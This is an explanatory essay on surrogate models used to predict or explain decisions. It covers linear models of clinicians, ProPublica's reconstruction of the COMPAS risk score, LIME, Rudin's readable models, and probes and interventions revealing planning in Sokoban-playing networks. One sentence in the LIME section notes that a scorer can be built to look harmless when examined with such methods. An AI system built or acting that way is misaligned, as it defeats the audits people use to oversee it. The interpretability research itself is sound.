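# Learned models of AI decision-making, and whether machine choices can be read like human ones

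## What a model of a decision is, and what it can get right

A model of a decision is a formula, a list of rules or a program that takes the facts a decision-maker had and returns the choice they would make. Economists date the practice to Daniel Bernoulli, who published a formula for choices between gambles in 1738. By the 1950s psychologists were fitting formulas to the judgements of clinicians. Computer scientists now do the same with AI systems, including game-playing programs and language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it). Many of these systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A simpler model is an attractive substitute because nobody can tell why a network made a choice just by looking at those numbers.

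Suppose a property website runs an AI system that compares two flats and picks one. A researcher collects several hundred of its picks and finds a formula that gives each flat points for location and size, and predicts the system's pick nearly every time. The formula is useful, but it may not explain why the system picked one flat over the other. A few terms help distinguish predicting a choice from explaining it.

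The *decision process* is the series of steps by which a system gets from its input (two flats) to its output (a choice between them). The researcher's formula is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model fitted to another system to predict or explain it. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Páez describes the aim as finding, for a given system f, a simpler model M such that M(x) ≈ f(x). This condition applies only to outputs, and Páez points out that such a surrogate carries no information about the algorithm inside the system it copies.

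*Fidelity* is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the system it models. *Faithfulness* is how closely a description matches the system's actual decision process. A surrogate can have perfect fidelity but very little faithfulness. An *as-if model* is used to predict choices without assuming that the chooser performs the same computation. Two researchers can therefore publish the same formula, one to predict choices and the other to describe how they are made.

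### Recovering attribute weights from choices

The numbers in the flat-picking formula are *attribute weights*, which measure how much each feature of an option counts in a choice. Engineers also use "weights" for the internal numbers of a neural network, but those are different and are called network parameters here. The usual way to recover attribute weights from choices between pairs of options is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for outcomes with two possible values.

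It starts by assuming that each option has a score, the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights. For a flat with location x and size y,

score = w₁x + w₂y

The method then assumes that the chance of picking flat A over flat B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the weights are 3 for location and 1 for size, and flat A is one point better on location but two points worse on size, the difference in scores is 3 − 2 = 1 and the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being picked. The computer tries different values of w₁ and w₂ and keeps the pair that makes the system's actual picks most probable.

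The ratio of the two weights shows how the chooser trades location against size. If the ratio is 3 to 1, one extra point of location makes up for losing three points of size. The overall magnitude of the weights measures how consistently the chooser follows these preferences. Doubling both weights leaves the trade-off unchanged but raises the 73 per cent to 88 per cent.

All of this assumes that scores are sums of weighted attributes. Logistic regression will return attribute weights even if the chooser adds nothing up, and a good fit does not rule that out.

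Readable models can also be hard to find. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (2024), Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths consider someone deciding whether to take a car based on yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is electric, white or cheap. The most readable model would give a weight of 1 to the attributes that matter and 0 to the rest. Computer scientists think no algorithm can quickly find the best such model in general. If the weights can be any numbers, a standard algorithm can quickly find a set that predicts well, but those weights won't necessarily show clearly which attributes matter. A researcher may therefore have an excellent predictor but no practical way to turn it into the kind of explanation they want.

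### Two programs that agree on every pair

Every flat has a location score x and a size score y, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine possible flats and 36 possible pairs. An adding program computes 3x + y for each flat and picks the one with the larger total. A tie-break program picks the flat with the better location and compares sizes only if the locations are equal.

The two programs make the same pick on all 36 pairs. In the adding program, size adds at most two points to the total and one step of location adds three, so size never overrides location there either.

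A researcher who sees only the picks cannot tell which program made them, and logistic regression gives the same result for both programs because it receives the same 36 records. (When the picks contain no errors, larger weights always fit slightly better, so the search never ends. Statisticians stop it with a small penalty on the squares of the weights. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the weights on these 36 pairs settles at exactly three to one.) Someone studying the tie-break program would get the formula 3x + y, which has a fidelity of 100 per cent but describes an addition the program never performs.

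Now let size run from 0 to 4.

| Pair, as (location, size) | Totals under 3x + y | Adding program | Tie-break program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) against (0,2) | 3 and 2 | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,0) against (0,3) | 3 and 3 | no preference | (1,0) |
| (1,0) against (0,4) | 3 and 4 | (0,4) | (1,0) |

The last row separates them, but such rows are rare. There are now fifteen flats and 105 pairs, and the programs still agree on 99. The adding program is indifferent on four pairs, and the programs make opposite choices on only two. A researcher who tested 3x + y on a few of the new pairs at random would probably see it pass. To catch the difference, the researcher would have to work out where the rival accounts disagree and test those pairs.

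Even then, an additive model can be refitted to match the tie-break program. The formula 5x + y reproduces that program's choices on all 105 pairs, and if size ran to 9, a weight of 10 on location would work. On any finite range, a large enough weight can imitate a strict order of priority. The imitation can be detected because the fitted weight changes with the range, from 3 when size stops at 2 to 5 when size stops at 4. For a program that really adds, it would stay at 3. New conditions can therefore decide between two specific models, and a series of them can make weighing look like a poor account, but a modeller can always refit the weights.

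Some rival models of a decision cannot be separated by testing new conditions, because they always make the same predictions. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, the psychologist Hoffman (1960) imagined a judge whose verdicts follow the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. For positive numbers, this always equals X + Y, even though one formula squares, multiplies and takes a root while the other only adds. Hoffman concluded that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had discovered the mental process.

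### Linear models of human experts

Hoffman was writing about people. Researchers had begun to give clinicians files in which every fact was a number, collect their verdicts, and fit a weighted sum that predicted the verdicts from the numbers. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea back to Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who in 1923 suggested using such sums to study judges of corn.

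Weighted sums reproduced the ratings well. One of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores each, and the best weighted sum correlated .948 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the judge rated the same files again some days later, the two sets of ratings correlated only .876, so the sum matched the judge about as closely as the judge's inconsistency allowed.

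A more awkward case was a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales. He described an intricate method. He looked for overall patterns, treated some scales as pairs that mattered only when both were extreme, and largely ignored middling scores. A colleague's study turned that description into a model with products of scales and curved responses, and it correlated .88 with his ratings. A plain weighted sum of the eight scales reached .91. It would be easy to conclude that he was wrong about himself and was really just adding. The numbers don't license that, since one model built from one man's description may simply have rendered the description badly. (How far people's explanations of their own choices deserve belief is a question with a literature of its own.)

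Hoffman took the term *paramorphic* from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other. A paramorphic model of a judge likewise gets something right at one level of description but leaves the underlying process open. Hoffman took no position on what that process was. Two decades later, Dawes read him as holding that judges do not compute a weighted sum, which is a stronger claim than the 1960 paper makes.

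A model of a person's judgments can also be more accurate than the person. The best-known example is Goldberg's (1970) *Man Versus Model of Man*, which used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the eleven test scores to each clinician's ratings, then checked both the formulas and the clinicians against the patients' actual diagnoses. For 86 per cent of the clinicians, the formula was more accurate than the clinician. The margin was small, with a typical correlation with the diagnosis of .31 for the formulas and .28 for the clinicians, but formulas fitted to half the patients' profiles beat the clinicians just as often on the other half.

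Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians, unlike formulas, have off days. Fitting a sum to a clinician's ratings removes any valid insight that a sum cannot express, but it also removes random error, and here the error had reduced accuracy more than the insight had improved it. The formula was more accurate about the patients because it differed from the clinician. A formula's accuracy about patients is separate from its accuracy in predicting the clinician's ratings, and neither shows whether it describes how the clinician thought. Goldberg acknowledged in passing that researchers had used such models "probably somewhat inappropriately" to explain how clinicians combine evidence.

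Dawes and a colleague replaced the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each, so that higher test scores, for example, still counted in favor. On the psychiatric files, the random formulas correlated .30 with the diagnoses on average, compared with .31 for the formulas fitted to clinicians and .34 for equal weights. If random weights do about as well as weights fitted to an expert, the formula's success cannot be evidence that it captured the expert's particular priorities.

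In Dawes's most telling example, the decision process is known exactly. Experimenters had assigned values to ellipses by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. No attribute has a fixed weight under that rule, because the effect of each depends on the others. An equal-weight sum still correlated .97 with the assigned values. Dawes explains that sums do this well when increasing an attribute always moves the answer in the same direction, whatever the values of the other attributes. Many decisions meet this condition, so a good linear fit is weak evidence about how a decision was made.

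A better-fitting model can also be found later. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed the clinicians' ratings that Goldberg had used, trying models that take into account the scatter of scores within a profile as well as their level. These models fitted better than the weighted sum. According to the paper, earlier researchers had missed the non-linearity because they lacked a good non-linear model to test for it.

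### Whether the process matters

One response is that a formula only needs to predict decisions. The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case for this view, first with L. J. Savage in 1948 and then alone in 1953. He and Savage were writing about expected utility, the theory that people choose between gambles by multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. As Moscati (2023) recounts in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, they claimed only that people behave *as if* they did this calculation. They judged the theory by how well it predicts people's choices.

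Friedman's favourite illustration was an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by assuming that the player knows the equations of motion and solves them at the table. Nobody believes this happens, but the assumption works because a player who could not somehow reach roughly the same result would not be an expert. Friedman said the same of firms and profit, since firms that stray too far from the profitable course, for whatever reason, tend to go under.

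Many psychologists and behavioural economists found this unsatisfactory. Moscati quotes Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein, who held that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies "the actual causes of behavior". Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, made the same complaint about behavioural economists. They argued that behavioural economists had mostly added parameters to the old formulas to make them fit, without finding out how people decide.

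Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed an alternative, the priority heuristic, which works much like the tie-break program and doesn't multiply outcomes by their chances. A person choosing between two gambles first compares the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, the person takes the gamble with the better worst outcome. Otherwise the person compares the chances of those worst outcomes, where a difference of 10 per cent is enough to decide, then the best outcomes, and finally the chances of the best outcomes.

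Moscati replies that this too is an as-if model. Its proponents say that people use the heuristic only when neither gamble is clearly better, and they count a gamble as clearly better if, for example, its expected value is at least twice the other's. So a person would have to calculate both expected values before knowing whether to use a rule meant to spare them that calculation. This is a good objection to the heuristic. Moscati also argues that all the current models require more calculation than people can manage, and that people don't notice themselves doing it when they introspect. This broader argument depends on the limits of human arithmetic, so it is much weaker when the chooser is a computer, which can easily do a few thousand multiplications.

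Friedman's position has a weakness on its own terms, because even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to want to know the process. He insisted that a hypothesis must come with an account of where it works. The simple law of falling bodies, for example, works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. Knowing the process is often the easiest way to find such limits. Someone who knows that the flat-picking system stops at location can predict what it will do when a very large flat comes on the market, while someone who has only 3x + y will get it wrong, even after 36 correct predictions in a row.

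### Three tests

The following three tests apply to any model of an AI system's decisions, whether or not machines can choose in the full sense, which philosophers dispute.

The first test is whether the model predicts new decisions. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit any set of past decisions, so the model should be tested on decisions that weren't used to fit it. Its score should also be compared with a baseline, such as the score of a crude model like Dawes's equal weights, or how often the system makes the same decision when it faces the same choice twice.

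The second test is whether the model still predicts choices accurately when conditions change. The most informative changes are those for which rival models predict different choices, such as the pair (1,0) against (0,4), and researchers usually have to construct them. A good fit obtained by refitting the model after each change does not count as passing.

Last, a model can be checked against what is found inside the system. In 1960, Hoffman considered doing this for people using electrical recordings from the nervous system, but judged that such techniques had so far revealed little about thought. The prospects are better for artificial neural networks. A researcher can record all of a network's *activations*, the values it computes internally while processing an input, although recording them does not show what they represent. The researcher can also make a *causal intervention*, which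 means changing something inside the network and observing whether the output changes as the model predicts.

This test can distinguish the two flat-picking programs on the original 36 pairs, even though their picks never differ there. The adding program stores a total for each flat, and overwriting the lower total with one that exceeds the other makes the program switch its pick. The tie-break program has no total to overwrite, and it never reads the sizes when the locations differ.

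## The COMPAS risk score: rebuilding a hidden formula from its outputs

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product that rates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells it to American courts and jails. Staff question the defendant using a questionnaire, take other answers from criminal records, and receive several scores from 1 to 10. The company labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Officials have used the scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) is about their use in a New Mexico jail.

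The computer scientist Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that experts designed COMPAS, and that its documentation suggests people could follow the formula if the company published it. The formula did not come from machine learning, and it is hidden because it is a trade secret. That makes COMPAS a good first case, since outsiders had to infer a formula from its outputs without the added difficulty of a neural network.

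Some of the formula's inputs were known. The questionnaire has 137 items, according to ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom that investigated COMPAS in 2016. It asks, for example, whether either of the defendant's parents ever went to jail, but it doesn't ask about race. Northpointe told the reporters that its formula takes account of education and employment, but didn't disclose the calculations. The company's guide for practitioners presents the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance and problems with work or schooling, but doesn't give the weights.

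### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters built their surrogate. They filed a public records request and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They then fitted a logistic regression, the method used above for the flats, to data on 6,172 defendants to predict whether each defendant's score for general reoffending was medium or high rather than low.

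| Attribute | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 |
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 |
| Female | 0.221 |
| Each earlier offence | 0.269 |
| Misdemeanour charge (compared with felony) | −0.311 |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 |

ProPublica used the weight of 0.477 to report that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for the other attributes. That figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend within two years. Given the regression's constant of −1.526, such a man has a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9 per cent if he is Black. If he has ten earlier offences instead, the same weight raises the chance from 76 to 84 per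 cent, a relative increase of only a tenth.

The last row of the table shows that an attribute can help to predict the score without entering the formula. Whether a defendant went on to reoffend has a larger weight than race, but COMPAS cannot have used that fact, because the software produced the score beforehand. The reporters included it to compare defendants whose later records were alike. The type of charge may be another such attribute. Rudin says that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, yet the regression gives the type of charge a clear negative weight.

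### How a curve in age can look like an effect of race

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that the COMPAS score depends nonlinearly on age, and that a surrogate model that gets the shape of this relationship wrong can attribute some of age's effect to race.

Suppose the true score is 8 for anyone under 25 and 2 for everyone else. Group A consists of two people aged 20 and 24, and group B of two people aged 30 and 60. A researcher who knows nothing of the rule fits a linear formula with a weight for age and a weight for group. The best fit is

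score = 2 + 0 × age + 6 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

| Person | True score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20, group A | 8 | 8 |
| Age 24, group A | 8 | 8 |
| Age 30, group B | 2 | 2 |
| Age 60, group B | 2 | 2 |
| Age 23, group B (new) | 8 | 2 |

The formula reproduces all four original scores from group alone, which the true rule never uses. This is because a straight line in age cannot drop suddenly at 25, but the group label happens to change at that point in the four cases. The formula therefore gives the wrong score to a 23-year-old from group B.

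Adding that person to the data and refitting only partly repairs the formula. Age now gets a negative weight, but group A still gets about 2.2 extra points because the formula still treats the effect of age as a straight line. If the researcher replaces age with a yes-or-no attribute for being under 25, the formula fits all five records perfectly and the group effect disappears. This would not have worked with only the original four people, because everyone under 25 was in group A and no calculation could have separated the effect of age from the effect of group.

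ProPublica's regression was less crude than the straight line here, since it put age into three bands, with a boundary at 25. But it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If COMPAS scores fall steadily between those ages, and the Black defendants in that band are younger on average, the weight for race will include some of the effect of age. Rudin reports that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets her group has used. She concludes that COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond those correlations. She would call a regression like this one a summary of the predictions, and reserve "explanation" for a description of what the original model computes.

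### The developer's reply, and what remains hidden

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scores are equally accurate for Black and white defendants. It also cites *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016), which concluded that the journalists had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. When Rudin, Wang and Coker published their own criticism, the company objected that they had mistaken the formula in the practitioners' guide for the exact calculation. The three researchers replied that anyone reading the guide might make the same mistake.

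Part of this dispute does not depend on the surrogate. ProPublica also counted errors using only the scores and the later records, so correcting the regression's treatment of age would not change these counts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among defendants with those ratings, 63 per cent of Black and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a higher rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica stressed the unequal errors, while the company stressed the similar accuracy. Overall, 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of white defendants in these data reoffended. Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that when groups differ in this way, a score cannot in general equalise both measures.

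Outsiders still don't know the weights, the exact treatment of age, or how all the answers enter the score. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items are "needs factors" and play no part in predicting risk, which contradicts critics who describe COMPAS as a formula with more than 130 inputs. If race is not an input, the formula cannot use it directly, but education, employment or a parent's time in jail could still bring racial differences into the score. Someone with access to the software could change one answer at a time and see how the score changed, but the reporters had only records of people who had already been scored.

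### LIME: a surrogate for one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for researchers who can submit invented cases to a system. LIME fits a small linear model that approximates the system around one decision, not as a whole, on the theory that a complicated curve may look nearly straight close up.

Take a program that sorts online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain its verdict on one message, the researcher first describes the message as a list of words, each either present or absent. The computer makes several thousand altered copies, deleting a random selection of words from each, and runs every copy through the program. Each copy then gets an importance of

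π = e^(−D² / σ²)

where D is its distance from the original message and σ controls how quickly importance falls with distance. Copies that have lost a word or two count for much more than copies that have lost nearly everything.

Last, the computer picks a limited number of words and finds the weights that make this total as small as possible:

Σ π × (program's output − surrogate's output)²

The chosen words and their weights are the explanation. A positive weight means the word pushed the program towards its decision, and a negative weight means it pushed the other way.

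Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a program that classified 94 per cent of new messages correctly. For one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and are unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the collection, which its accuracy figure did not reveal.

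The same idea would have worked on the invented risk score. A researcher could take the 24-year-old from group A and make up people a few years older and younger, in both groups. Their scores would change at age 25 but never with group, so group would get a weight of about zero. But everyone similar to the 60-year-old scores 2, so all the weights there would be zero. Those weights accurately describe how scores vary among similar people, but they don't explain why 60-year-olds score 2.

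The result also depends on which pieces a researcher chooses to remove. If a program labels brownish photographs "retro", removing patches of a picture won't reveal the role of the overall tint, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. A decision may also be too irregular for a linear formula to fit, even among very similar cases, although the researcher can measure and report the error. A developer can also build a scorer to look harmless when examined with these methods.

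### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin thinks that for decisions such as bail, researchers should stop fitting surrogates and use a model that people can read from the start. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and defendants don't know whether theirs is one of those cases. If it agreed every time, she says, nobody would need the original. The problem with COMPAS remains even when agreement is very high, because the surrogate may still rely on different attributes from the original.

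Her alternative for Broward County is three rules that a program called CORELS found in the data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, the rules predict no arrest. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, also found that a simple linear predictor could match COMPAS, as could people with little or no criminal justice expertise. CORELS fitted the rules to arrests, not to COMPAS scores, so they are a replacement for COMPAS rather than a surrogate and don't explain how it works.

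Rudin argues that, for data in tables with meaningful columns, a model can be readable without predicting less well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other, and being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but a readable model did just as well. She also argues that for many datasets, a large number of different models come close to the best possible accuracy, and the more of these there are, the more likely it is that one is readable. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular task.

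Vidal and Ferry agree that readable models are preferable where they work, but say that more complex models often predict better and that people still need explanations of them. A single decision tree, which follows a series of yes-or-no questions to an answer, rarely predicts as well as a large collection of trees on complex tasks. Readable models are even harder to build for images. Rudin's example is a network from her own group that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that it is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. It shows which parts it compared, but it still uses a neural network to determine how similar they are, and that step is no easier to read than before.

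Readable models also take expertise to build, and finding the best one can be very hard computationally. CORELS needed less than a minute for the Broward data, but according to Vidal and Ferry it works only on data with few attributes. Companies also make money from secret formulas, and Rudin thinks only regulation can solve that problem. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists or, as a milder rule, making their sellers report how well readable models perform. Her case is strong for bail scores, because researchers have tested the competing models on the same defendants and the secret one had no clear advantage. It is weaker where nobody has yet built a readable model that performs comparably.

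### Surrogates that match a model everywhere

Some models do have a perfect surrogate, although Rudin wrote that explanations "cannot have perfect fidelity". In 2020 Vidal and Schiffer showed how to turn a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting, into a single tree that gives the same answer for every input. According to Vidal and Ferry, the forest's tests divide the inputs into regions, and the algorithm works through these regions to find the smallest tree that agrees with the forest in all of them.

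The difficulty is the number of regions. A forest that uses 20 attributes and divides each at ten points can have 11²⁰ regions, more than 600 billion billion. The algorithm can avoid examining them all, but the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every case in a time that grows manageably with its size. Even checking whether a given tree always agrees with a given forest is NP-hard, although checking whether two single trees agree is easy. The smallest tree that matches the forest exactly may also be too large for anyone to read.

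Researchers have obtained related guarantees with less computation by starting with a few inputs. Emine and colleagues (2025) remove trees from a forest and adjust the votes of the rest until the smaller forest agrees with the original on a short list of cases. A second program then searches for any input on which the two disagree. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the process repeats. When the search proves that no disagreement is left, the two forests are equivalent. Yajima and Matsui (2026) reduce the work by requiring agreement only on inputs that resemble the available data. This sensibly excludes cases that probably don't exist, such as a teenager with forty convictions, but it also gives up the guarantee for real people who are unusual.

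An exact surrogate would settle part of the COMPAS dispute. If a tree matched the score for every possible defendant without using age, then age could not affect the score. The tree still wouldn't show how the software computes the score. For example, a single tree can match a forest's outputs without taking a vote among many trees, as the forest does. Building an exact surrogate also requires access to the original model, which Northpointe's critics never had.

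### What a high fidelity score can miss

Most surrogates are approximate, and researchers judge them by fidelity. For numerical predictions the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the original model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with 1 for a perfect match. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92, but against the actual costs it scored 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear model fitted directly to the costs did better than the surrogate, scoring 0.78.

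Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate left out. Goldberg's formulas, by contrast, beat the clinicians they imitated because they left out the clinicians' random errors. A surrogate may omit noise or the most valuable thing the original learned, and we cannot tell which from fidelity alone.

The drop is so large that part of it may come from differences in how the models were fitted or tested. If all the linear fits were ordinary least squares on the same records, the figures would imply that a linear correction could remove about 85 per cent of the network's remaining error, which would be surprising in a well-trained network.

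In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on that comparison, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80 per cent of incomes, then fitted a linear surrogate to it. Within that range, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 and it predicted prices less accurately than the network. For the top tenth of incomes, which were not in the training data, fidelity was almost the same, but the surrogate predicted prices more accurately than the network.

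## Sokoban and chess programs: looking for a plan inside the network

A surrogate can also imitate a program that makes a long series of decisions, such as one that plays a game. The program's *policy* is the rule that determines its action in every situation. Many programs learn a policy through reinforcement learning, in which the program plays repeatedly and training software adjusts the network's parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. The trained network is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

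*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for copying a network's policy into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of questions. According to *MAVIPER* (2022), VIPER works in rounds. It trains a tree on records of what the network did, then has the tree play the game. It looks up what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, adds those answers to the records and trains another tree. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

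VIPER also concentrates on situations where a mistake matters most. It measures this as the difference in value between continuing to follow the network's policy and taking the worst available action. If the worst action would lose 8 points in one situation and 0.1 in another, the first is 80 times as likely to enter the next tree's training data.

According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), tree copies of a network play badly when a tree cannot approximate the network well. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that people cannot follow deep trees, even though a computer can always list the tests that led to an action.

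Even a surrogate that copied a network's choices perfectly would not reveal whether the network looks ahead, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out. For example, if a chess program finds each move by working through the next six, an enormous table of its answers would play identically without looking ahead.

### A game that punishes short-sightedness

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small grid with walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A single careless push can make a level impossible to solve long before the player runs out of moves.

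In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network design called DRC that plays Sokoban very well. Its training is "model-free", meaning it is given no simulator to consult and no procedure for searching through possible moves. Yet it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before acting. That looks like planning, but it could also come from a large collection of learned habits.

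Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to decide between these explanations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a DRC agent on levels with an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets, and it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it chooses what to do.

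The network's design made the search for a plan easier. It has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and it recalculates all the activations three times before each move. Bush and colleagues call each recalculation a tick. They guessed that any plan involving a square would be stored in that square's activations.

### Reading future moves with probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it up, down, left or right, or would never do so. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. The researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent finish each level and recording what it did.

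For each of the five possible answers, the probe multiplies the square's 32 activations by 32 learned numbers and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. The probe has only 160 learned numbers, so it could hardly solve a Sokoban level by itself.

"Never" is the correct answer for most squares, so a probe that always gave it would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a probe finds every square with a given answer and never gives that answer for other squares. Probes that read the middle layer's activations had an average F1 across the five answers of .93 for box pushes and .86 for the agent's movements. Baseline probes given only the contents of the square scored .25 and .23, respectively. Adding the eight surrounding squares raised those scores to .52 and .46.

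The researchers also tested whether the agent stores a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". Probes that predicted the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better with the network's activations than with the board itself, even though they could read an entire layer. The agent apparently stores its moves more as directions tied to squares on the board than as an ordered list.

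### Watching the arrows change

Applying the probes after every tick shows how these maps develop. In one level, the arrows at first showed a box moving down a short corridor to a target. That push would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from the side of the box it needed to reach. Over the next few ticks, arrows marking a longer route that worked replaced the ones along the corridor.

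Bush and colleagues describe this as the agent evaluating a plan and realising that it will fail. They observed one set of arrows replacing another, in levels they had designed to make the changes easy to see. The examples fit their description, but they don't show what caused the replacement.

The researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 ticks before it could move. During the wait, the arrows predicted what it later did steadily better. In a series of snapshots from training, the agent began to solve more levels when given a wait at about the same time as the arrows became readable.

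The maps also grew from both ends, with some arrows extending forward from boxes and others backward from targets. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can save a lot of work because each half covers only part of the distance.

### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

All this leaves open an objection: information that a probe can read may have no effect on what the network does. (Probes can also produce false positives in other ways.) Bush and colleagues answered it with causal interventions. A probe has 32 numbers for each answer, and adding those for "never" to a square's activations raises the total for "never" there:

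new activations = old activations + the probe's numbers for the chosen answer

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow to the first square of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random numbers of a similar overall size.

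| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe numbers | Agent's route, random numbers | Box's route, probe numbers | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random numbers varied widely between attempts, but the probe numbers worked much better in nearly every comparison. The weakest case was changing a box's route in the first layer.

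In the examples the researchers give, they set only the first arrow of the long route, and the agent formed a plan for the rest. That is hard to explain unless the network uses the arrows to build a route. The researchers renewed the "never" marks at every step, so the agent could have been avoiding the marked squares one at a time, but that alone would not easily explain its plan for the rest of the long route.

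### How the network draws a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tried to explain how the arrows get there. They studied another DRC network with the same three-layer design. Each layer has 32 activations for every square. One of these activations, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected them all and found that 59 represented future paths. For example, a high value in a "down" channel means a box on that square will go down.

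The network extends these paths with *kernels*, small grids of parameters that calculate a square's new value from the squares around it. In a simplified example, a straight corridor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 5.

| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | → | |
| After one round | → | → | | → | → | |
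| After two rounds | → | → | → | → | → | |

One kernel copies the arrow forward from the box, another copies it back from the target, and the two chains of arrows meet. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their parameters are smaller, so paths tend to turn only when they cannot continue straight.

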